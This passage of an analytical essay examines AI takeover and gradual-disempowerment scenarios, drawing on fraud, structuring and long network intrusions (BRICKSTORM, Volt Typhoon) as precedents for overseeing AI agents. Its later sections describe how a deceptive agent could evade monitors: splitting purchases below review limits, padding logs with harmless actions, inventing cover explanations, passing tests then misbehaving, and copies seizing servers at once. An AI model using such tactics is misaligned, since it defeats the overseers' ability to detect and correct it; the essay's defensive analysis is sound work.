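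The danger begins when society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. A few systems fail during a war, natural disaster or cyberattack. Their failure creates conditions that other systems did not encounter in training, so those fail too, and frightened people make further mistakes. Influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from controlling the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate. People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but after this one they would face capable systems they could not remove.

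Christiano also describes a version without violence, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. The orders they give in response may have no effect either.

The slow failure leaves society dependent on automated systems, which makes the sudden failure possible. Christiano sees no sharp boundary between a system whose target has gone badly wrong and one that no longer pursues its target.

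### Four combinations of number and speed

The breakdown Christiano describes is sudden, but it consists of many separate failures rather than a single decisive act. The number of acts and the speed of the catastrophe don't always go together, so there are four combinations of one or many acts with a sudden or gradual catastrophe.

| | Harm arrives within days | Harm unfolds over years |
|---|---|---|
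| One act | An AI agent in control of a nuclear arsenal launches it | A parliament gives AI systems permanent control of the state, with no way to take it back |
| Many acts | Thousands of automated systems fail one after another during a crisis | Organisations replace people with AI until nobody can reverse the change |

The familiar cases are a nuclear launch, in which one act does sudden harm, and the slow replacement of people, in which many acts do gradual harm. Many acts can also do harm quickly in a chain of failures, such as a market crash driven by automated trading. If each failing system made two more fail within an hour, a single failure would lead to 1,024 new ones in the tenth hour and more than a million in the twentieth. No single failure would need to be serious, but people would have no time to study the trend before responding. A takeover could happen the same way if thousands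 of copies of one agent each seized one server on the same night.

The parliament's vote is a decisive act whose harm comes slowly, like Ord's example of an irrevocable decision to give up technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues quote Bostrom's related 2002 warning that near-term choices might make a slow decline inevitable.

Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, an example from Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is a harmless precedent. It settled a dispute over how far apart railway rails should be. Most British trains still run on the gauge it chose, because changing it would mean rebuilding tracks and trains together. But that gauge already had far more track in 1846, so the Act may only have hastened the result.

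The harm may come long after control is lost. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Davidad, who expected an irreversible loss of control within one to five years but human extinction only in 10 to 20. Mowshowitz thinks the loss would be at least partly a matter of degree, in which case no single act would mark it. But he also thinks the point of no return may already have passed, now that anyone can download R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. That claim is very hard to test, since a slow catastrophe would have done little visible harm so far.

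Single decisive acts still often go with sudden takeover, and accumulated small acts with gradual disempowerment, though the definitions do not require this. When harm takes years, people can normally reverse the decision that caused it, so the harm continues only if many people keep making similar choices. Separate people rarely act within the same few days, so sudden harm usually has one source. But a single irreversible decision can cause harm over years, and thousands of systems can cause sudden harm if software links them so closely that they fail or act together.

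### Slow build-up, sudden end

A single catastrophe can also change speed partway through. In a reply to Vredenburgh, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that how a risk builds up is separate from how bad the outcome is. A sudden nuclear war could leave survivors living at subsistence level, while AI systems might gather power slowly and then destroy humanity all at once.

One agent could plan the slow gathering of power, as in Bostrom's covert preparation phase. Power could also build up without a plan, because organisations might give AI systems control of factories, banks and weapons for ordinary commercial and military reasons. A later system with hostile goals could then use that control. In this case, investigators would have no plot to discover while organisations were handing over control.

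Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a similar sequence. They expect economic and strategic pressure to push society into a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. The cause might be a system with harmful goals or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger.

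Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, but a long stay in this state would be dangerous because even a small yearly risk accumulates. For example, if each year carried a 2 percent chance of a fault serious enough to cause a loss of control, the chance of at least one such fault in 50 years would be 64 percent. This assumes a constant yearly risk, but better safeguards would reduce it and growing dependence on AI would increase it.

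People could also cause the sudden event. Jedlička thinks history might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time until unrest or revolution broke out, seemingly without warning. A revolt might stop the spread of AI if it succeeded, or strengthen the existing order for decades if it failed.

### Would aligned AI warn its users?

Kulveit and colleagues hold that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique from August 2025, disputes this. It argues that if alignment were solved, leaders could ask a truthful AI system about the future, and it would warn them if they were about to lose power. The people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would have every reason to listen, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The critique also argues that people would still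 own the companies. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners, and if they did earn wages, governments could tax them.

The critique accepts that most people could lose influence because owners and officials would no longer need them, but it calls this a concentration of power among humans. It estimates that the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The distinction may not matter much to someone who owns little and has lost the vote.

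Mowshowitz had already answered a related argument from the economist Tyler Cowen, arguing that anyone who insists on approving an AI system's decisions will lose to rivals who don't, until ownership means little. Suppose that companies in which people approve every major decision grow by 5 percent a year, while companies that leave those decisions to AI grow by 15 percent. If the AI-run companies start with 10 percent of the market, they will have about half after 25 years and 91 percent after 50.

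But human owners of the AI-run companies might still receive the profits and decide how to spend them. Competition gives owners a reason to stop managing their companies, but not to give away their shares. Mowshowitz's answer therefore also requires that people set up AI systems that nobody owns, or that owners can no longer tell what their systems do with the money. The history that Kulveit and colleagues cite only partly supports this. England's landed aristocracy lost power during the industrial revolution despite its wealth, but other people gained that power.

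*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also sets out a more persuasive version of the scenario it criticises. About 20 leading AI companies compete, and although honest AI is available, most customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. These customers come to accept that AI systems spend part of the world's resources on worthless aims of their own. People who want honest advice use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth shrinks.

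In this version, AI is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. According to the critique, this middle state is unlikely to last because developers would have millions of AI systems working on alignment. Those systems would probably either solve the problem or be too misaligned to help.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as airline passengers choose where to go without flying the plane. Whether people can still change the systems' goals or replace them is therefore a better measure of disempowerment than the number of decisions AI makes.

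### Would people notice in time?

Jedlička criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. People in these scenarios put up little opposition, whereas workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Jedlička also expects different laws and institutions to produce different outcomes in China, Europe and the United States instead of one worldwide decline.

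Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, though they mention that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law inspired partly by fears of automation. They add that a European ban on AI development might not change policy in the United States or China, which would expect to gain economically by continuing.

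Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing the problem would be enough, because gradual disempowerment also weakens the strikes, votes and protests that people would use against it. Christiano similarly said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that if the world delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers, people would have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers would be powerful enough to block any attempt to reverse the change.

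The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough to correct their mistakes. If public understanding has already declined too far, people may not recognise the problem even at an early stage.

Jedlička's objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline seem less likely, but resistance could still fail. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so resistance would be most effective before AI could replace the people resisting, which would probably be before the harm was obvious.

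*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving most work on the problem until later, because a slow process would give people time to study it and powerful AI to help them. But the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover. The writer Benjamin Todd says it could take 5 to 10 years, and Mowshowitz, who cites him, thinks the point of no return could come even sooner. The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act after proposing it, and set most of the rules to apply two years after that. A government that moved at the same pace and waited for clear evidence before starting could spend all of a five-year decline preparing its response.

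## Fraud in small sums and structured deposits as precedents

Financial regulators have dealt for decades with people who split a large theft or transfer into pieces too small to attract attention. Their experience shows that the law can treat many small acts as one, but also that officials can easily mistake ordinary business for such a scheme.

### Ten million dollars in charges of $10 or less

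In March 2010, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked a court in Illinois to stop a fraud that had been running since at least 2006. Unknown people had placed more than $10 million in false charges on over a million credit and debit cards. According to the FTC, the charges ranged from 20 cents to $10, and each card received only one. The *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010) cites the old saying that it is easier to take a dollar each from a million people than a million dollars from one.

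The fraudsters invented more than 100 shops, gave them the tax numbers of real companies with similar names, and listed victims of identity theft as the owners. This persuaded payment processors, which handle card payments for shops, to open merchant accounts for them. The fraudsters also used spam email to recruit at least 14 "money mules" in the United States, who set up 16 dummy companies, received the money and wired it abroad. One mule later told the judge that four years of this work had never seemed illegal.

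Computerwoche's *FTC says scammers stole millions using virtual companies* gives slightly different totals of $9.5 million from 1.35 million cards, or about $7 a card. About 94 percent of the charges went uncontested. Someone who spent half an hour recovering $7 would earn the equivalent of $14 an hour, and the phone numbers on the card statements were no help. A refund would not have helped the other victims.

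Each victim saw one charge, and each card issuer saw only its own customers' charges. The processor First Data could see more, because it held 110 of the 116 fake merchant accounts the FTC found, but those accounts appeared to belong to unrelated businesses. If the money was spread evenly, each account took about $20,000 a year, which would be unremarkable for a small online shop.

The FTC had received more than 1,000 complaints, roughly one for every 1,300 cards. It could also trace the money to the 16 companies, which together held at least 323 bank accounts. The fraudsters could split the thefts among a million people, but they had to gather the proceeds before using them. The court froze the companies' assets, which stopped the scheme. But the FTC had not identified the people behind it, and its lawyer conceded that they could start again.

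Banks also watch the share of a merchant's payments that customers reverse, which can reveal a fraud even when each payment is small. In cases announced in December 2023, the Justice Department alleged that several networks had lowered this rate by mixing their unauthorised charges with large numbers of tiny sham payments. For example, if customers reverse 60 of 1,000 stolen payments, the rate is 6 percent. If the fraudsters add 9,000 sham payments, the rate falls to 0.6 percent, though they have stolen just as much.

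### Structuring and the daily total

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. A customer could easily avoid a rule that applied only to single transactions, so banks must add up each customer's cash deposits, and separately their withdrawals, over a business day. *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation*, guidance from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and $6,000 in an employer's account on the same day. The bank must report $11,000 if it knows the same person made both deposits.

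The daily total does not catch someone who deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Tuesday. Section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code covers that case with a separate offence, structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to stay below the sum that triggers a report. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, sets out that the government must prove the person split the transactions, knew that banks report large ones, and intended to avoid the report. The person need not have known that structuring is a crime, and the money can come from a lawful source.

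The case of Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, shows the difference between the two rules. According to the 2015 indictment, Hastert had agreed to pay someone $3.5 million to compensate for and conceal past misconduct. From 2010 to 2012, he made 15 cash withdrawals of $50,000. In April 2012, bank staff asked him about them, and from July he took out less than $10,000 at a time. By December 2014, he had taken out another $952,000 in at least 106 withdrawals, averaging about $9,000 every eight days. The indictment charged him with structuring these smaller withdrawals and lying to the FBI about them. He pleaded guilty to structuring and received a 15-month prison sentence.

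Hastert was withdrawing his own money, and his earlier withdrawals of $50,000 were not structuring, because he had not tried to avoid a report. Part of the evidence of intent was that he switched to smaller withdrawals soon after the bank questioned him. A monthly limit of $10,000 would have caught these almost at once, because they averaged about $32,000 a month. But if the limit applied to deposits, it would also have caught every shop that deposited more than about $400 in cash each working day.

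Banks therefore need to use some judgement as well as add up transactions, and they must separately report activity that looks suspicious. A 1988 Treasury ruling, reproduced in Chanrobles' *Appendix A to Part 103*, describes a customer who used cash to buy between $9,000 and $9,900 in cashier's cheques every day. The customer also tried to use a different teller for each purchase and avoided giving a name or address, which is stronger evidence of intent than the amounts are.

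The $10,000 threshold has not changed since the 1970s, when that sum was worth several times as much as today. Banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, according to Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee Republicans urge FinCEN to finalize BSA rule* (2026). It also cites a 2024 finding that law enforcement had accessed 5.4 percent of such reports. At that rate, investigators would leave about 20 million of the 2025 reports unopened.

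The *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, a U.S. House bill, would raise the reporting threshold to $30,000 and update it every five years. Benesch's *The "Streamline Act" Seeks to Raise Reporting Thresholds* (2025) describes a Senate bill with the same figure. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury was considering higher thresholds that would also depend on how long a bank had known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Near the Mexican border, however, the government has lowered the threshold. Some money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026).

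The lower the reporting threshold, the more deposits a culprit has to make. Moving $1 million without a report takes about 34 deposits if the threshold is $30,000, 100 if it is $10,000 and 1,000 if it is $1,000. A lower threshold gives tellers more chances to notice something odd, but it also overwhelms them with reports about honest customers.

### What an aggregation rule has to define

The daily total is an example of an aggregation rule, which applies to the combined total of related small acts. Such a rule must define which acts belong together, how long to keep counting and what total matters. US law sets these terms differently for different harms.

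| Subject | What the rule adds together | Period | Total that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at a bank | Transactions by or for one person, at all branches | One business day | Over $10,000 |
| Cash carried across the US border | Cash moved by one person, alone or with others | One day, or any number of days if the aim is to avoid a report | Over $10,000 |
| Damage to computers | Losses to one or more victims | One year | At least $5,000 |
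| Unfair business practices | Harm to all affected consumers | No fixed period | "Substantial" injury |

The third row comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The law adds up losses across victims, so a hacker who costs each of 100 victims $60 in a year has caused a loss of $6,000, which can turn damaging a computer from a minor offence into a serious one.

The border rule, as set out in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, adds together sums carried on different days only if the traveller split the money to avoid a report. A traveller who carries $6,000 on each of two ordinary trips, a week apart, need not report anything. If the traveller split the money to avoid a report, the two sums count as $12,000. The rule therefore covers people who spread money over several days without adding up every honest traveller's trips,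 but officials have to prove what the traveller intended.

Adding up acts over a long period catches slow schemes but also includes more innocent activity. A broad definition of related acts catches groups of accomplices only if someone can see that they are connected. The card fraudsters hid the connection by making one operation look like more than 100 businesses. Hastert withdrew money from accounts at several banks, and banks don't have to count a customer's transactions at other banks.

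### When lawful businesses fit the pattern

An honest shop can produce the same records as someone structuring deposits. For example, if its insurance covers only $10,000 in cash on the premises, the owner has good reason to go to the bank whenever the till approaches that amount. The deposits would cluster just below the reporting threshold for years.

From fiscal year 2012 to 2015, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, took $130.6 million in structuring cases through civil forfeiture, which lets the government keep property without convicting its owner. The inspector general examined a sample of these cases and found that people had obtained the money legally in 91 percent of the 278 investigations where its source could be established. Techdirt's *Investigation Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals* quotes the audit's finding that 252 cases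 had no evidence of an illegal source or other illegal activity, and that 210 of those involved cash businesses such as restaurants and petrol stations.

A narrower count, of cases where the money was lawful and, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017), the auditors also found no breach of tax law, comes to 231, or 83 percent. The government kept $17.1 million from those cases, an average of about $74,000 each.

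Splitting deposits to avoid a report is an offence even when the money was earned legally, so neither figure measures the share of owners who were innocent of structuring. Some of them may well have split deposits for that reason. But Congress created the reports to help the government find other crimes, and the seizures mostly failed to serve that purpose.

Agents relied mainly on the pattern of transactions and usually interviewed owners only after taking the money, which made mistakes more likely. TIGTA found that owners gave a realistic explanation or defence in 54 investigations, and in 43 of those it found no sign that the agents had considered it.

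The IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing legally earned money in structuring cases except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations that led to civil forfeiture fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015, and Congress wrote a similar limit into law in 2019. The reporting rule stayed in place, but the IRS generally needed more than a pattern of deposits to seize someone's savings.

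### Why long frauds cost more, and why bank staff must take leave

Small thefts by employees also add up. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people cheated or stole from the organisations they worked for. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months, $168,000 for those lasting between 19 and 24 months, and $1.115 million for those lasting more than five years.

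These losses seem to grow more by simple addition than by feedback. For frauds lasting up to five years, dividing each duration group's median loss by the midpoint of its time range gives about $8,000 to $15,000 a month, with no steady rise from shorter to longer frauds. The association's own overall figure is $9,400 a month.

Some of the difference between short and long frauds reflects who commits them. Owners and executives typically stole for 23 months and took $475,000, while ordinary employees stole for 8 months and took $50,000. The study also covers only discovered frauds, so it can't show how much the most patient thieves take.

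Many banks try to catch such frauds sooner by making staff in sensitive posts take unbroken leave, often two weeks. This works because some thefts need constant attention to stay hidden. Suppose a clerk pockets a customer's $1,000 loan repayment. To hide the theft, the clerk credits that customer with the next customer's payment, covers that customer's missing payment with a third, and so on. Someone's payment is always missing, but never for long enough to cause a complaint. When the clerk goes away, a colleague credits each payment to the right customer, and one customer's $1,000 never appears. A single day off would not be enough, because the clerk could repair the records the next morning.

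Organisations that required leave or rotated people between jobs had a median loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for those that did neither, and their frauds lasted 8 months instead of 12. The ACFE's web page for *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) also lists refusal to take holidays among the warning signs with the highest losses, a median of $250,000. But these figures do not prove that leave prevents theft. Organisations with a written code of conduct also lost half as much as those without one, and a document alone is unlikely to have that effect. Well-run organisations probably have more of these controls and also catch thieves sooner for other reasons.

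### What carries over to AI

An AI company could impose a version of compulsory leave by giving an agent's work to another model for two weeks. If the agent had been altering records to hide something, the replacement might notice the discrepancy. The replacement would have to be a different model, because a copy might recognise the scheme and continue it. Leave would reveal less about an agent that had gathered its access openly. Unlike a thief hiding missing money, an agent with 50 properly approved permissions has nothing to cover up in the records, and it could resume work with all of them.

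Aggregation is harder to apply to AI agents. Money has a common unit, so two deposits of $5,000 are worth as much as one of $10,000, and banks record both. A company could total an agent's spending or computing hours in the same way. But permissions have no common unit, so counting them wouldn't distinguish the five that together give control of a company's servers from any other five. Reviewers would have to work out what the whole set allows the agent to do, which requires knowledge of the company's systems.

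Trust and political influence have no standard unit, and nobody records each change in them. Pollsters can ask people whether they trust their government, but the answers don't show which of a billion AI-written messages lowered that trust, or by how much. A legal limit on the messages' combined effect would be hard to enforce because officials couldn't tell how much each company had contributed.

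Even where records exist, they may not be in one place. A company that runs its model for thousands of customers is in a similar position to First Data. It could hold evidence of what all the copies are doing but treat that evidence as the separate business of unrelated customers, many of whom expect confidentiality. If people run downloaded copies on their own computers, the developer has no records of that use.

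A capable agent could also learn the rules used to monitor it. The card thieves kept their charges under $10 because they expected fraud filters to ignore them, and Hastert changed his withdrawals after the bank asked about them. An agent that knew its overseers reviewed purchases above $1,000 could split its spending into purchases of $900. If they tracked the share of its actions that looked suspicious, it could add thousands of harmless ones to lower that share, as the fraudsters did with sham payments. Varying the limits without notice would make this harder, much as unpredictable reactions can deter salami tactics between states.

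The seizures show why a pattern should not be treated as proof, though a mistake has different consequences for software. Losing $74,000 may force an innocent shop to close, while withdrawing a permission from an innocent agent for a week mostly causes delay. Overseers should still look for an ordinary explanation first, and check it themselves, since a deceptive agent could invent one.

All these precedents fit patient accumulation better than unplanned aggregate harm, because each involves a culprit. Structuring requires an intention to avoid a report, and a thousand government offices that each replace a few clerks with AI have no such intention. The FTC's rule on unfair practices comes closest to covering such harm, because small injuries to many people are added together under it, but it still applies to the conduct of particular businesses. A judge could stop the card fraud by freezing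 the assets of 16 companies, but would have no equivalent order to give a thousand offices that had each acted lawfully and for sensible reasons.

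## Long network intrusions as a model of slow preparation

Long network intrusions are the closest human precedent for an AI agent that prepares slowly. The card thieves took money with every small act, but a spy inside a computer network may go for years without taking anything obviously valuable, because the aim is to be in place when the access becomes useful. Security specialists call this kind of skilled, long-term intruder, who often works for a state, an advanced persistent threat.

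### From entry to use

In a long campaign, the intruder first gets in, often through a neglected device that connects an office to the internet. They then secure a foothold, such as a hidden program that lets them return even after someone closes the original way in. From there they spread through the network, collecting passwords and moving to more important machines. They may then wait, doing just enough to keep their access working. Finally, they steal documents, demand a ransom or shut something down.

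Most of these steps do no visible damage, and many look like ordinary work. An intruder using a stolen password appears in the records as the employee it belongs to. But staff change their passwords and companies replace old machines, so an intruder who only waited would gradually lose access. Each time the intruder renews that access, defenders have another chance to notice.

### Criminals who act at once and spies who wait

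Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and their detection. In *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, reports a median of 14 days for its 2025 cases, up from 11 in 2024. For espionage cases, the median was 122 days.

The difference comes largely from what the intruder wants. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, earns nothing until the victim knows about the attack. In 44 percent of ransomware cases, the attackers revealed the intrusion themselves, and the median dwell time was nine days. Spies usually lose their access if the victim discovers them, so they have good reason to stay hidden.

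Criminals are also getting faster. One gang often breaks in and passes the access to another, and the median time between the break-in and this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to the executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Many gangs now also destroy backups, so the victim must pay the ransom or rebuild.

The 2025 intrusions varied widely in length, which the median does not show. Defenders discovered 41.5 percent of them within a week, but about 6 percent had lasted more than a year. Mandiant attributes the rise in the median largely to espionage and to North Koreans who use false identities to get hired as remote IT workers. But among the cases it investigated, the share of intrusions lasting more than six months fell from 13.4 to 11.6 percent.

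Dwell-time figures also cover only detected intrusions. Suppose that 200 intruders break into networks, and defenders find 100 after a median of 14 days but never find the others. The published figure would be 14 days, even though half the intruders stayed as long as they liked. If the 20 who took longest to find had hidden well enough to escape detection, the published figure would be even lower. A falling median can therefore mean better detection or better hiding. Mandiant's median was 416 days in 2011, and some of the fall since then probably reflects better detection, because victims now discover about half of the intrusions themselves, compared with 6 percent in 2011.

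### BRICKSTORM and the missing ten months

BRICKSTORM is a hidden program that intruders have installed on network equipment where ordinary security software doesn't run. Their targets included American law firms and technology companies. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues at Google and Mandiant, 2025) reports that the intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and two partner agencies, attributes the program's use to hackers working for the Chinese state. China denies this, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers used Brickworm malware to breach critical US infrastructure*.

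Companies commonly delete their logs, the records of who connected to what, after 90 days. A company that discovers an intrusion on day 393 therefore has no logs for the first 303 days. In those ten months the intruders got in, established a foothold and probably did most of their spreading. In many cases Yoder and colleagues could not establish how the intruders had got in. A company in that position can't be sure it has closed the way in or knows everything the intruders took. Mandiant warns that such a company may have to assume the worst and disclose it.

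Defenders cannot reconstruct an intrusion that lasts longer than they keep their logs. Mandiant advises companies to keep administrative logs from network devices for at least a year. That is much better than 90 days, but it would still lose the first four weeks of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion, including the initial entry. At one victim, the intruders had access from April 2024 until at least 3 September 2025, about 17 months, according to Security Affairs' *BRICKSTORM backdoor exposed*.

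Long retention also helps only if the records exist and survive. Security teams often did not monitor the affected devices, and the intruders erased some of their traces. In several cases they had removed BRICKSTORM, and investigators found it only in old backups of the machines. The intruders also prepared for partial discovery, typically by working through one infected device and keeping two or more others in reserve. A defender with an independent 80 percent chance of finding each of three infected devices has only a 51 percent chance of finding all three. At one company, the intruders installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had begun and set it to stay inactive until a date months away.

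An AI company that deleted its agents' records after 90 days would have the same trouble with a plan that took a year. It could list the permissions an agent held today, but not check how the agent had used the earliest ones. Storing a year of records could take only a few large hard drives. If 100,000 copies of a model each take 1,000 actions a day, and each action needs two kilobytes, the total is 73 terabytes. Privacy is a harder problem, since many customers would object to a company keeping such detailed records of their business for years.

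### Volt Typhoon

The BRICKSTORM intruders used their access to read the email of key people and copy software. Volt Typhoon, another group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, seems to have had a different aim. CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had kept access to some of them for at least five years.

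Once it had working passwords, the group did little, returning to the same organisations over several years mainly to check and renew its access. At one organisation, it probably copied the central password database from three servers over four years. It may sometimes have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, when a login would have looked odd. In one confirmed case, it reached a system that controlled physical equipment and could have moved to a second.

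The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt such equipment, and they feared it would do so during a crisis or war. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) describes the expected conflict as one over Taiwan. The agencies inferred the group's intent from its choice of targets and its lack of interest in ordinary secrets, since the advisory describes no actual disruption. Microsoft had reached a similar conclusion in May 2023, but with only medium confidence.

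If the agencies are right, Volt Typhoon's small acts made one decisive act possible. No single login harmed anyone, but a command that would have failed before the group stole its first password could now cut off a city's water. Even so, a few days without water in several cities would cause far fewer deaths than Chin's threshold of several million. The case is strong evidence that a patient group can stay hidden for years, but it does little to show that the group's preparations would be enough for a catastrophe.

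The campaign continued after it was exposed. In early 2024, US authorities disrupted a network of hijacked devices that the group used to hide its connections. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* that the group then relied more on short-lived chains of other hacked devices, which it could rebuild in less than two minutes. The researchers who traced these chains have notified hundreds of victims and consider their count incomplete. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who say the victims include Energy Department facilities.

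### How an AI agent differs from an intruder

An AI agent may begin with access that an intruder needs months to obtain. Its owner gives it passwords and permissions on the first day, so there is no break-in to detect. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that governments should treat AI models in sensitive posts like human insiders, who can do harm with their legitimate access. The US military already runs AI models on classified networks. The nearest human parallel is the North Korean IT workers, who also received their access from an employer. Their median dwell time was 122 days, the same as for espionage, and several of their intrusions lasted more than a year.

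Legitimate access also makes wrongdoing harder to prove. An intruder's presence in a network is itself proof, but an AI agent is allowed to be there, so investigators would have to show that it had misused its access. Dwell time would be hard to measure too, because it would start with the agent's first step towards a hidden goal, which might be a request that any honest agent would make.

An agent could also outnumber a hacking group, which has to recruit and train people. With enough computing power, the agent could assign a copy of itself to every system it wanted to watch, and it might need less time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to gain control of AISI's hardest test network. If an agent could do the same in a real company, defenders would not have years to find it.

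But having many copies can also help the defender. Yoder and colleagues never saw the BRICKSTORM intruders reuse a program sample or web address across victims, so a list of those found at one company was little use to another. Copies of an AI model, however, share the same weights. If a company learns that a certain situation leads one copy to misuse its access, it can recreate that situation for other copies and search all their records for similar behaviour.

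An AI developer's greatest advantage as a defender is that it owns the model. It can retrain the model and, before deploying it, test it in many staged situations that tempt it to misbehave, which a company can't do with the hackers in its network. The developer can also switch the model off or give its work to a different one. Volt Typhoon recovered from the US action because its people were out of reach and could find other devices to hijack, but a model that runs only on its owner's servers has nowhere else to operate from.

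Replacing models also limits how long an agent can prepare. Companies retire their models within months, so a plan that needed five years, as long as Volt Typhoon had, would depend on successors that shared the agent's goal.

Testing and retraining may fail. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that no pre-deployment test can detect an agent that behaves correctly in tests and misbehaves only after deployment. This is true by definition, so it doesn't show that any real agent would pass every test. Retraining might remove the misbehaviour that testers saw but leave its cause in place.

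Owners also have to use the control they have. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 AI industry leaders, officials and other experts what would most improve AI security. Better systems for managing and auditing agents' permissions came third in importance, which suggests these experts find the present ones inadequate. Some of the team work for companies that sell AI security or oversight, although outside reviewers checked the paper for bias.

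On balance, the differences favour defenders as long as every copy runs on machines the owner controls and the owner can manage without the agent. If either condition fails, defenders lose much of this advantage. An owner who could not find all the copies would be like a company searching its network for hidden intruders, and these intruders would have started with legitimate access.

### Harm without an intruder

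Network intrusions, like the fraud cases, involve a culprit, so the comparison doesn't cover harm that nobody plans. A security team could confirm that every login was genuine and every permission properly approved while a thousand government offices lost the ability to work without AI.

Rules on insiders come slightly closer to covering such harm. The US definition of insider risk that Pistillo and colleagues quote includes harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so it covers careless staff as well as spies. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* compares a dangerous agent to an employee who sincerely holds a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. But in both cases investigators are looking for an insider whose own actions damage the organisation, and they would find none in the thousand offices if every agent had done exactly what its owner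 wanted.

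## What "worst case" means for one act and for a series

An investigator might check every AI agent in a thousand offices and find that none committed a disastrous act, yet the total harm from their small acts could still be catastrophic. A defender therefore has to limit both the largest harm any single act could do and the combined harm of many small ones.

### A million acts, calculated both ways

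Suppose that AI agents take a million actions, and that each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise does no harm. The chance that none of them causes one is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

which leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. If each action instead did exactly a millionth of the harm of a catastrophe, and the harms added up, the millionth action would complete the catastrophe with certainty.

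The expected harm of an action is the same in both cases, so an overseer who knew only the average could not tell which danger to prepare for. But the remedies differ. Halving the number of actions would still leave a 39 percent chance of catastrophe in the first case, while in the second it would prevent one, although half the harm of a catastrophe would still be very bad. Developers who tested 10,000 actions of the first kind would have a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Testing 10,000 of the second kind would do 1 percent of a catastrophe's harm, enough for anyone who added it up to see the problem.

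The 63 percent figure assumes that actions fail independently, but copies of one model share the same flaws. Suppose one model in ten has a flaw that causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 actions, and the other nine never cause one. The average risk is still one in a million per action, but a company that picks one of these models at random and runs it for a million actions faces a 10 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 63 percent. If the company has picked the flawed model, however, catastrophe is almost certain.

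The certainty in the second case assumes that the harm lasts. At 1,000 actions a day, the catastrophe would take 1,000 days. If people repaired 1 percent of the accumulated harm each day, the total would level off at a tenth of a catastrophe, where daily repairs would equal the new harm.

In principle, a limit on total harm also limits the harm from each act, unless other acts undo some of it. But a running total counts only harm that has already happened, so it would stay at zero until an agent released a pathogen. A limit on each act controls the total only if someone also limits the number of acts. If each act may do up to a thousandth of a catastrophe's harm, a thousand acts can still add up to a catastrophe.

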